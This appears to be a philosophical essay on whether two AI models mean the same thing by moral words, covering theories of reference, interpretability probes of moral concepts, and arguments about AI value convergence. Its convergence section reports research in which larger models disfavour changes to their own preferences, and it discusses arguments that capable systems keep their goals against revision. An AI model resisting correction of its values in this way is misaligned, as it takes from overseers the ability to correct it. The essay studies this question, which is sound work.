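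Sometimes the right concept depends on our preferences. Under the soccer rules of 1866, players were off-side if they were closer to the goal than the third-last opponent. Today's rules use the second-last opponent instead. A referee who applied the old rule today could describe the players' positions accurately and still be using the wrong concept, but only because people now prefer a different game.

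In a 2020 draft, Dasgupta applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Humans judge by "moral status" and machines by "shmoral status". Both speak truly, and he argues that no fact privileges either standard. Suppose that something has moral status if it can suffer, and shmoral status if it can carry out long-term plans. During a power cut, there is only enough electricity for either a ward of newborn babies or a computer running one of the machines, which can plan but can't suffer. The humans correctly say that only the babies have moral status, and the machines correctly say that only the machine on the computer has shmoral status. Both sides could accept both claims and still want the electricity to go to different places.

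As the published chapter develops it, the argument against a privileged standard needs three premises:

1. A judgment is fully objective only if its truth and the rightness of its concepts are both independent of those who make it.
2. Concepts can be right independently of us only if there are irreducibly normative facts about which concepts to use.
3. There are no irreducibly normative facts.

Someone could resist the first premise by following Williamson in calling any claim "objective" if it is true whatever anyone thinks. This would change which claims are called objective, but it wouldn't help decide how to allocate the electricity. A naturalist can resist the second premise by appealing to elite properties, but this works much better for *electron* than for moral status, because the "tasty" example suggests that whether a property is elite has no bearing on how to treat anyone.

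The third premise is the most contestable. Non-naturalist realists believe in exactly the facts it denies, and Dasgupta acknowledges that readers attached to objectivity can keep it by believing in those facts too. These readers could then say that moral status is the right standard and that the machines are using the wrong one. Clarke-Doane would reply that the machines could accept this and still ask whether to follow the "right" standard or the one that is right-twin.

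People who prefer different soccer rules can play on different fields, but the babies and the computer need the same electricity. If the third premise is true, humans and machines have no fact to appeal to and would have to bargain, find a compromise both could live with, or fight.

### A and B with nothing left to learn

Suppose A and B use "wrong" to refer to different properties, and each knows every truth it can express with the word. If they share what they know, each can accept that the other's verdict on the second patient is true in the other's sense of "wrong". Neither has found a mistake to correct, but A still recommends the vaccination and B advises against it.

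A shared referent might not end the conflict either. Suppose someone proves that "wrong" refers to overriding consent in both systems' output. A then has to accept that the vaccination would be wrong. If A's policy was to advise against whatever is wrong, it will change its advice. But if its policy was to advise against whatever lowers wellbeing, and it used "wrong" only because it assumed the word referred to that, it could stop using the word and keep its advice. The hospital can't learn from a theory of reference which policy A has.

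An ardent realist would say that if A keeps its advice, it is ignoring what reality favours. Clarke-Doane would say that A knows what is wrong and that its policy is to follow something else. The two could agree about every fact concerning the patient and about what A will recommend, and the hospital would still have to decide whether to take A's advice.

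## What fixes the reference of a language model's moral words

Horgan and Timmons put their two communities on separate planets. Neither community learned its moral words from the other, so it is plausible that the words refer to different properties. If A and B are language models, they may not be separate in this way. Both first learned to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of human writing, where "wrong" appears in novels, court judgments and family quarrels. Their developers then trained them to judge acts. A and B may therefore be more like two English speakers with different moral views than like people from two planets.

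### Deference

Putnam couldn't identify elms, but his word "elm" still referred to them because other English speakers could. He called this reliance on more knowledgeable speakers the *division of linguistic labour*. Philosophers say that a speaker who relies on others in this way *defers* to them.

Tyler Burge extended the idea in 1979 to people who misunderstand a word. In his best-known example, a man who has had arthritis in his wrists for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he is mistaken. But he is still talking about arthritis, not some other disease that thighs can have, and he accepts the doctor's correction. Burge concluded that what the man believes depends partly on how the people around him use the word.

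If A and B defer to English speakers about "wrong", the word can refer to the same thing in both systems even though their verdicts track different properties. At least one of them would then be mistaken about the secret vaccination, as the patient was about his thigh. They would disagree as two English speakers do when one cares most about wellbeing and the other about consent.

Deference fixes the reference of "wrong" less easily than that of "elm". When botanists say which trees are elms, nearly everyone accepts the answer. No group has the same authority over "wrong", and someone who hears that most moral philosophers reject their view rarely concludes that they have misused a word. Burge's example suggests that a speaker can defer to the whole community instead, but some people in it judge the vaccination much as A does and others much as B does. So deference gives A and B a shared referent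 only if those people already have one. For example, deference could give two models that learned from Putnam's and Nozick's books a shared referent only if Putnam and Nozick, who disagreed about welfare spending, were talking about the same thing.

### Whether a model's words refer at all

Ants crawling through sand might leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", but we wouldn't say the ants had referred to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares the trail with the same sentence in a text message from Luke, who has just read it in a short article and knows nothing else about Peano. The sentence is false, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. But Luke has still said something about Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it leads back to Peano.

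Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model that writes the sentence may be like Luke. A common objection is that models have only had access to strings of symbols, and that strings alone cannot determine what they refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have a history. People wrote "Peano" because of Peano, and the model got the name from them. So the important question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled this, but they count the fact that models converse in ordinary ways as some evidence that they do belong.

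In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Steffen Koch makes a similar argument based on Saul Kripke's account of names, in which a name keeps its referent as it passes from speaker to speaker along a chain. Koch argues that the chain can continue into a model's output, and suggests that the same is true of words for natural and social kinds. Green calls this strategy needlessly controversial in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, and Koch has since defended it.

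The extension beyond names matters here because "wrong" isn't a name. If a natural property regulates how people use "wrong", a model could inherit the word's referent as it inherits the referent of "water". If expressivists are right, the word has no such referent, and a model could learn only how people use it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models' words mean anything, because they think meaning depends on intentions that models lack. If a woman says that a bat is stuck in the window, what she has said depends on whether she intends to talk about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Deferring to others, or using a word to mean what they mean by it, also takes an intention. In an example of Kripke's, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. The name now refers to the aardvark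 because this person does not intend to use it as others did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even an implicit intention to defer, because training teaches them only to predict *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words.

One of their reasons is weak. They point out that a model encodes "bat" the same way whatever the word means, but this is true only of the model's first step. Later steps add information from the surrounding words, so the model can represent the animal and the piece of equipment differently. This doesn't undermine their main point, because representing a difference is not the same as intending to communicate it. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that if reference requires an intention, it must be an undemanding one, because small children refer to things without thinking about their linguistic community. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

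Some philosophers try to explain how a model's words refer without appealing to intentions of its own. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that human chains of communication reach a model's output, but allows that the output can get meaning from its designers' intentions. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) adapt theories of human reference to AI. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye report the view, a system can refer to whatever is the main causal source of the information it received in training. They object that, on this view, if most of a model's training data about people called Muhammad concerns a famous boxer, the model would refer to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score.

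Another approach is closer to moral functionalism. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People don't learn what "justice" means by perceiving justice, and a model can learn from text how the word is connected with others, just as it can learn the connections between "wrong", "blame" and "permissible".

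Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that very different things can share a structure. An electrical circuit can follow the same pattern as the word "and" without meaning anything. A moral functionalist can partly answer this objection, because Jackson's definition replaces only the moral words with variables and leaves words like "killing" with their usual meanings. But then a model's moral words can get their referents this way only if its other words already refer.

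Researchers in language processing are divided on whether a model trained only on text can understand language in a non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half agreed that it could.

All three views in this dispute favour a shared meaning for A's and B's moral words, unless something has interfered. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that readers give a model's output a pretended meaning by treating it as if a competent English speaker had written it. Hospital staff would do this with both systems, so they would read "wrong" as the same English word in both reports. If Koch is right, both systems inherited that word, and if meaning comes from designers, it was probably the word their designers had in mind. But if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, only the readers of A and B can really disagree, not the systems themselves.

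Mandelkern and Linzen mention the complication that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, because its training text comes from many kinds of people. This could make it indeterminate what the model's words refer to. They add that people's words are also indeterminate in this way, but less so. If "wrong" were indeterminate between two properties that differ in the doctor's case, neither A's verdict nor B's would be definitely true.

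### What further training could change

Developers can deliberately use a moral word as a label without its English meaning. If A's developers decide to print "wrong" whenever a program predicts a fall in wellbeing, and could just as easily have chosen "red", the label shares only its spelling with the English word.

A harder case starts with a model that already writes ordinary English about morality. Suppose its developers show it thousands of acts and reward it for writing "wrong" exactly when the act lowered a survey-based wellbeing score. The model's verdicts come to match the score perfectly, but nobody has told it to use the word in a new sense.

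A philosopher who relies on deference can say that the model still uses the English word and now has odd opinions. McPherson's point about propaganda applies here, since people can acquire beliefs through a very bad process and still talk about the same thing as everyone else. The model's response to correction would help test this claim. If someone argues that the vaccination was wrong because the patient had refused it, the model might treat the refusal as a reason to reconsider its verdict or as irrelevant to what "wrong" means. The second response would suggest that it no longer defers.

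On Boyd's theory, what the model's word "wrong" refers to depends on whose use of the word we consider. If the model is one English speaker among hundreds of millions, its training hardly affects what regulates "wrong" in English. If we consider its use alone, the survey score now regulates the word, and the score could diverge from wellbeing. If people began to give more cheerful answers because their employers could read them, the model's verdicts would change with the answers. Boyd also requires that some users of a word be good at finding out about the property it refers to. This model has become good at finding out about survey answers, so its word "wrong", considered alone, may not even refer to the lowering of wellbeing.

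Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière give a similar reason for looking at what the training rewarded. According to Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, they hold that a model's internal states refer to something only if the states carry information about it and training selected them for carrying that information. Learning from human text selects states that help predict what people will write about right and wrong, while the later training selects states that help predict the score. A model trained in both ways may have some states of each kind, and the same ones may not be active every time it writes "wrong".

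Functionalists would look at what else the model does with the word "wrong". Suppose it still infers that people who act wrongly deserve blame and owe an apology, and that nobody may do what is wrong. The word then keeps most of the role English speakers give it, and the property that best fits this role may be the same as before, in which case the model's new verdicts would be mistaken. If the training had also removed all such inferences, a functionalist would say that the model no longer used "wrong" as a moral word.

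The two theories can therefore have different implications for a model whose developers retrained only its verdicts. Within the model itself, the retraining changed the property that regulates its moral word but left the word's role mostly the same. Cappelen and Dever ask a similar question about a cancer detector that is trained further, and they think some such cases remain open until speakers decide how to use the word.

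AI systems might also come to use a moral word mainly among themselves. Suppose thousands of copies of B negotiate contracts with one another and call a move "wrong" when it overrides a party's consent. New models learn the word from these exchanges, and eventually no human reads or corrects the exchanges. The chain of use still leads back to English, and each new model may, in some sense, use the word as the earlier ones did.

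That might not be enough to preserve its referent. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and used the name for the island, although he meant to use it as others did. On Boyd's theory, consent could similarly come to regulate "wrong" among the copies of B, though the referent would not change on any particular day. On a functionalist theory, the copies' own shared beliefs would increasingly determine the word's role. The copies might then really be like the people of Moral Twin Earth, if "wrong" still guided what they did.

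Models can also influence what a community's words refer to. *Technohybridism* (2026) asks how a community's use of its words changes once people regularly read models' outputs. If doctors, teachers and courts consulted A for decades and adopted its standard, the English word "wrong" might slowly come to refer to lowering wellbeing. A's verdict on the doctor could then go from false to true without any change in A. We would also learn less from A's deference, because A would be deferring to people who had learned the word partly from A.

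### What moral words track inside models

The table of 2,000 verdicts shows only what A and B output. *Interpretability* researchers examine the calculations that produce those outputs. A model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, which it revises over many layers. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a feature of the text from these numbers, such as whether a sentence is about fairness. In an *intervention*, researchers change the numbers or switch off a component of the model and see whether the output changes.

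Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes on three open models from the OLMo family. The probes followed Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The probe for each concern was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, and tested on another 8. Each probe defines a direction in the space of the model's activations. Two directions have a *cosine* of 1 if they are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

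In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity between the six moral directions was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six nonmoral concepts such as tense and topic. So the model represents care and liberty as distinct, but more closely related than an arbitrary pair of concepts. Since A's standard resembles care and B's resembles liberty, this is some evidence that a model can learn both from human text without merging them.

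Reblitz-Richardson also made probes for dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as care and liberty when the doctor vaccinates the patient. The directions for the two concerns explained only about 12% of the direction for the dilemma, though this was 2.7 times as much as directions for unrelated concerns explained. A model's representation of a dilemma is evidently not just the sum of its representations of the two concerns.

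All six probes classified every test sentence correctly at their best layer, but there were so few test sentences that the true accuracy could be below 80%. Moral sentences also tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether this difference explains what the six directions have in common.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They found a direction for each of five moral concerns and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven models trained only to predict text, all five directions separated posts about the relevant concern from the rest, though sometimes only slightly. These distinctions therefore existed before further training, which sharpened the one for care in Llama-3.1-8B and blurred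 all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

This fits the suggestion that models learn their moral distinctions from human writing. But these models were further trained in the ordinary way to follow instructions, so this does not show which distinctions would remain after thousands of rewards for matching a wellbeing score.

Yu and colleagues also added one of the directions to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. The directions therefore affect what the models answer, and are not just patterns that a probe happens to find.

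Such a direction may still have little to do with morality in particular. When a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a component that affects the answer might be responding to the moral content, to the request for any judgment, or just to the word "morally". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote 282 pairs of phrases, had 242 of them rated by five people who didn't know the study's purpose, and kept 227.

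| Kind of pair | Pairs kept | Example (better or worse version) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Other norms (prudence, manners, taste, evidence) | 107 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | The harvest after steady rain or severe drought |

They concentrated on *attention heads*, components that bring in information from earlier words. They had used earlier tests to choose the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral answers. For each new pair of phrases, they ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output from the better phrase, and measured how far the answer moved.

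The ten heads were not specific to morality. When the prompt contained "morally", their share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00). When it didn't, their share was slightly smaller for moral pairs (0.90). Removing the heads reduced the typical model's preference for the better version by 23% in moral pairs and 28% in pairs about other norms. The models seem to use much the same machinery to judge that mocking a child is wrong and that trusting a dubious statistic is unwise.

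Liga and colleagues also tested activation patterns that an earlier search had identified as moral. These patterns mostly responded to the word "morally". When "morally" came at the end, they were at least 70% as active for nonmoral phrases, such as the one about the harvest, as for moral phrases, and they nearly disappeared without it. A researcher who had tested only moral sentences could easily have mistaken them for a representation of moral wrongness.

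The models can still tell moral matters from others. When Liga and colleagues asked them to complete "is a matter of", each of the 14 models gave the highest probability to the same standard as the human raters for 81 to 92% of the phrases. In seven of the eight models tested, interfering with the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% and affected other verdicts less or not at all.

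None of this shows whether these models' use of "wrong" tracks wellbeing or consent, because Liga and colleagues counted differences in both harm and consent as moral. But one of their smaller tests bears on A's standard. They wrote 23 sets of phrases in which the same harm falls either on someone else or on the person who acts, such as driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt or one's own. Each model judged them with and without "morally" in the prompt, which gave 28 comparisons. In 11 of them, the preference for the better version was stronger when the harm fell on someone else, and in none was it weaker. A would treat the two alike, since it counts only total wellbeing. So at least some of these models don't judge quite as A does, and they might judge the man with the miserable hobby less harshly.

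### Why neither method settles reference

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can show that a model's numbers contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a classifier given the output of Liga and colleagues' ten heads identified which standard a phrase involved with 83% accuracy. It did exactly as well with ten heads chosen at random, although those had far less effect on the verdicts. A probe might likewise find information about consent in A, even though A's verdicts do not depend on it.

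An intervention can show that the information affects the verdict. If researchers changed only B's representation of whether the patient had agreed, and B's verdict on the doctor changed from "wrong" to "not wrong", this would be good evidence that B's use of "wrong" tracks consent. But what a word tracks may not be what it refers to, as the Earth Oscar's use of "water" in 1750 showed. A brain scientist who made him say "water" by stimulating his brain would have learned what triggered the word without learning what it referred to.

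Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case in which we could learn even less from a model's internals. If the people who wrote the training text had spoken a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings, the model would have ended up with the same parameters and produced the same output. They conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept the example and draw a different conclusion, since Putnam's two Oscars could also be exact duplicates and still mean different things by "water". Two identical models could refer to different things because the people they learned from did. If so, we couldn't find the difference by probing or intervening on the models.

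Such experiments can still provide evidence needed to apply theories of reference. They could show whether B's verdicts improve as its representation of consent becomes more accurate, which matters on Boyd's theory. They could also show whether changing that representation changes whom B blames and what it advises, which matters to a functionalist. If B deferred to English speakers, researchers would also need to look outside the model, at where it learned the word and whose corrections it accepts.

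## What follows for the claim that AI systems will converge on objective values

Some realists would expect A and B to give the hospital the same advice once they became capable enough. They reason that if there are objective moral facts, sufficiently capable AI systems will discover them and act on them.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, thinks that if objective moral facts are discoverable, superintelligent systems are "much more likely to discover those facts than humans", and also more likely to act on them. Lu does not find this entirely reassuring, since such a system's actions might look alien to us. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives about 60% odds that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) attributes an earlier version of this idea to Derek Parfit and Peter Singer,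 who hoped that moral insight might come from the same capacity that lets us work out how to achieve our goals.

The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* gives the argument in six lines, which run roughly:

1. There are true facts about morality.
2. Greater intelligence tends to produce truer beliefs.
3. So greater intelligence tends to produce truer *moral* beliefs.
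4. Moral beliefs constrain final goals, because believing that something is wrong is a very good reason and motive not to do it.
5. So superintelligent agents will probably have goals that fit their mostly true moral beliefs.
6. So superintelligent agents will probably be moral.

The *orthogonality thesis* in the title comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent system could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal.

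Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts, and even that these facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them. But a system might be an excellent planner and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. He borrows an example from Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Perhaps that preference is irrational, but he could still be very good at planning how to satisfy it.

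The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, while the convergence claim is about which minds are likely. Both could be true if a brilliant mind devoted to counting sand is possible but nobody is likely to build one. The forum post therefore argues against Stuart Armstrong's stronger version of the thesis, on which high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues against separating intelligence from values, on the grounds that the two evolved together in living things because both serve survival and growth. This is a fair reason to doubt that real agents' goals are arbitrary, but a poor reason to expect those goals to be moral, because organisms such as tapeworms survive and grow without morality.

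### From moral facts to convergence in three steps

To get from "there are objective moral facts" to "capable AI systems will converge", a realist needs three further claims:

- **Reference:** the systems' moral words refer to one property.
- **Belief:** the systems come to believe the truth about that property.
- **Action:** those beliefs govern what the systems do.

In the forum post's argument, lines 2 and 3 are about belief and lines 4 and 5 are about action, but no line is about reference. Suppose that "wrong" refers to lowering wellbeing when A uses it and to overriding consent when B does. As the systems become more intelligent, A's beliefs about wellbeing and B's beliefs about consent become more accurate, so line 3 holds for both. If each also avoids what it believes is "wrong", line 4 holds too. But the hospital still gets opposite advice about the second patient, and the two systems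 may never converge.

On Boyd's theory, if different properties regulate the two systems' uses of "wrong", the word refers to a different property in each system. A realist could answer that one property regulates both uses. But in Väyrynen's defence of Boyd, convergence is the evidence for a shared referent, so a realist who relies on that defence can't also use the shared referent to predict convergence.

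The main answers to the twin case have different implications:

| View | Do the words refer to one property? | What convergence would still require |
|---|---|---|
| Causal regulation by different properties | No | A change in what one system uses the word for, or in what it pursues |
| Moral functionalism | Only if one property best fits both roles | True beliefs that govern action |
| Reference magnetism | Yes, if one property is elite enough | True beliefs that govern action |
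| Reference fixed by the word's practical role | Yes | True beliefs |
| Non-naturalist realism | Yes, if something connects the word to the property | Knowledge of non-natural facts, and action on it |
| Expressivism | They don't refer to a property | A change of attitudes or plans |
| Different properties, real disagreement | No | A change of attitudes or plans |

Reference magnetism is the most helpful of these to a naturalist who expects convergence, but it may make true belief harder to reach. In the earlier calculation, both systems' word "wrong" referred to a third property, M, and they shared 105 mistakes. A and B could settle all their differences and still make those mistakes. To converge on the truth, they would have to discover M, which neither had been tracking.

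If a moral word's practical role fixes its reference, then little more is needed to show that AI systems will act on their moral beliefs, since a word has that role only if it guides what its user does. But the role doesn't specify which acts are wrong, so it gives no reason to expect the systems' moral beliefs to converge.

Expressivists can accept that A and B might converge. They deny only that a discovery about wrongness would explain the convergence. Two systems might come to condemn the same acts because they had learned more about patients, or because their developers had trained them in similar ways.

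### Whether a system would act on what it knew

Even two systems whose moral words refer to the same property, and which have no false moral beliefs, might behave differently. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, discusses Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon's argument that people can reconsider their goals on moral grounds, so a superintelligence could too. Dung agrees that it could, but thinks it would usually have no reason to. If a footballer's only goal is for her current team to win, that goal gives her a reason not to change it, because she might then join the opposing side. Similarly, a system whose only final goal doesn't involve morality will usually serve that goal best by keeping it, whatever it knows about morality.

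Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, separates several things that Müller and Cannon's argument conflates. A system might be able to reflect on its goals but not do so, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision. Häggström expects a superintelligence to think hard about the goals it pursues as means to its final goals, but he considers it highly uncertain how much it would reflect on the final goals themselves in ordinary circumstances.

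Dung assumes that the system already has a definite final goal with no place for morality. A system that wanted to do *whatever is right*, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*, would have good reason to revise its narrower aims when it learned something new about right and wrong. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this attitude part of what it calls "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". Forethought thinks most people are more like someone who wants to help the poor and believes this is best, but isn't prepared to change course if something else turns out to be better.

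Whether AI systems converge on objective values depends on what they want before they learn any moral truths, and moral realism doesn't determine what that will be. This holds whether or not moral beliefs motivate by their nature. If they don't, people could all learn the moral truth and ignore it. If they do, Forethought points out, people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to learn it. Bostrom adds that a strong enough desire for something else could outweigh a motivating belief.

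### Agreement that rises and then stops

Early evidence of convergence would probably be more frequent agreement among more capable systems, but systems whose moral words refer to different properties can show the same trend.

Suppose early versions of A and B are bad at judging wellbeing and consent. Each misjudges 20% of the 1,000 acts by its own standard, and their errors are independent. On the 900 acts where the standards give the same verdict, the systems agree if both are right or both are wrong. On the other 100, they agree only if exactly one of them slips. Later versions make fewer errors:

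| Error rate of each system | Agreement on the 900 acts | Agreement on the 100 acts | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 612 | 32 | 644 |
| 10% | 738 | 18 | 756 |
| 0% | 900 | 0 | 900 |

Agreement will stop at 900 acts, though someone who saw it rise from 644 to 756 might expect it to reach 1,000. On the acts where the two standards differ, the systems agree less with every improvement.

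Forethought gives a similar reason for distrusting moral agreement among people. Someone who thinks a good life is full of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want will both favour curing diseases, because health helps with nearly everything. With much better technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss and the second for something quite different, and each might think the other's ideal life a poor one. People also conform outwardly to avoid trouble. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

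Forethought also argues that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now may diverge with more of it. Two walkers who set off from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres, whichever way each is heading, but may be far apart after 100 miles. Forethought concludes that convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, though far from guaranteed. If realism is false, it sees little reason to expect different people to end up in exactly the same place. Even two classical utilitarians would do so only if they agreed on which of a vast range of possible experiences are best.

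The walking comparison assumes that reflection is at least partly random. A realist will say that both walkers are looking for the same town, but whether they are is the point in dispute, and their still being close together is no evidence for either side.

### Whether models' values grow alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models come to prefer the same things as they become more capable. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then gave each outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$, chosen so that the formula

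$$\text{chance of picking the first outcome} = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}$$

matched the model's choices as closely as possible. Here $d$ is the gap between the two averages, scaled down when the model's choices are noisy, and $\Phi$ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns it into a probability. If the averages are equal, the probability is one half.

Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' utilities by cosine similarity and ranked the models by score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The higher two models scored, the more similar their utilities were. As scores rose, utilities also varied less among models with similar scores. Mazeika and colleagues call this *utility convergence*.

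Some of the trend may come from declining noise, as with A and B. The weaker models often contradicted themselves, preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, but such cycles made up less than 1% of the sample in the largest models. Two models that answer partly at random can't resemble each other closely, so similarity would rise as the models became more consistent, up to the level their underlying preferences allowed.

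The preferences also don't look much like objective values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A realist can say these are mistakes that will disappear in better models, but larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own strongest preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes, but it fits Dung's prediction that capable systems will tend to keep their existing goals.

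In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading models made decisions in 3,000 real-world dilemmas, and the values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. The models' average results also correlated at 0.99 with those of 47 human participants. If the models had found moral facts that people tend to miss, we would expect a larger gap between the models and the people. We would expect this close match if the models had learned their values from human writing.

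If A and B gave opposite verdicts on only 5 of the 1,000 acts, their verdicts would have a correlation of about 0.99. They could still be tracking different properties, so their moral words could have different referents.

In the same experiment, the values that models endorsed in a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values they showed in the dilemmas, compared with 0.41 for people. Two models could therefore endorse the same values and make noticeably different choices, though the choices in this experiment were only answers to questions, not actions.

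*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares language models' judgments of 116 short moral stories with those of a representative sample of Americans. Within each developer's range of models, the larger ones were further from the human average. Most models' judgments put more weight on care and fairness, relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than people's did. Training could explain this difference, because the people who write most of the text on the internet are not a representative sample of Americans, and developers train their models further to be considerate. A realist who shares the models' priorities may instead see the difference as moral progress.

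*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that performance varied less among larger models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The paper suggests this is because larger models either approach a common moral profile that reflects their training data or become more consistent without coming to share values.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that a single model's moral judgments can shift with the language of the question. If the model had learned which acts are wrong, the language should make no difference, just as 3,677 is prime whether the question is in English or Hindi. The finding is some evidence against the view that current models already agree because they have learned the moral truth, but it isn't decisive, because a model may reason less well in some languages.

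### Whether models' pictures of the world grow alike

A realist might look for convergence inside the models instead. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as models improve, their internal representations approach a shared statistical model of the world, even if one model learns from text and another from pictures. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues tested whether different models place similar items close together. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that models' evaluations, like their descriptions of the world, may converge.

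Later tests have weakened the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks deeper or wider can raise the usual similarity scores. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores that chance produces when the items are shuffled. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items then disappeared. The models still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart they are. Two models might both put "theft" next to "fraud" and otherwise organise their concepts quite differently.

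That result is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction can remove the overall trend because of how it treats the best match among a model's layers, so overall convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that lost their trend differ from those that kept it in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover neighbours or the whole arrangement.

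*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, among models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained models resembled each other less than untrained models with random parameters did. On a similarity measure called CKA, the trained models scored 0.612 and the untrained ones 0.864. The untrained models had learned nothing about reality, so they resembled each other because engineers had built them in similar ways. The paper attributes the similarity that survives training to this common design and to common data.

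If the hypothesis were true, it would make little difference to A and B. Wellbeing and consent are both real features of the world, so a perfect shared representation of the world would include both. A and B could represent the patient, the refusal and the vaccine identically, and A could still call the vaccination "not wrong" while B called it "wrong". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more general point that similarity between representations does not by itself determine what they represent. Convergence of this kind would therefore show at most that capable systems come to share beliefs about the natural facts.

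### What shared training data predicts

Language models learn from many of the same web pages and books, and Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that this explains why the models' preferences become more alike. If twenty students learn history from one textbook, the best students will agree with each other most because they remember it best, and they will also agree about whatever it gets wrong.

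A shared-data explanation therefore predicts that agreement will rise with capability, that models will agree closely with people, and that they will share some errors. A realist can predict rising agreement too, so we can't tell from the trend alone which explanation is right. *The Specification Trap* (2025) asks how anyone would know that a system had found the moral facts and not just the patterns in a biased sample of human behaviour.

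Testing models on unfamiliar cases doesn't rule out that they agree because of their training. Suppose we asked several models whether a company may enslave an intelligent alien species that no law protects, and told them to reason from scratch. If they all said no, they might have worked it out, or they might be relying on training, since they have read a great deal about slavery and their developers have trained them not to recommend it. The instruction to reason from scratch doesn't erase that training from their parameters.

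A better test would control what the models learn. Researchers could train several models from scratch on the same science, history and everyday facts about people, but on different moral writing. For some models, that writing would come only from authors who judge acts by their effects on wellbeing, and for the rest, only from authors who give consent priority. The researchers would use more than one kind of network and not train any model further on moral questions. They would then ask the models for verdicts on acts like the 100 problem cases, let them reason and argue at length, and ask again.

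| Models compared | Before reasoning | After, if shared moral texts explain agreement | After, if inquiry produces agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same moral texts | High agreement | High agreement | High agreement |
| Different moral texts | Low agreement | Low agreement | High agreement |

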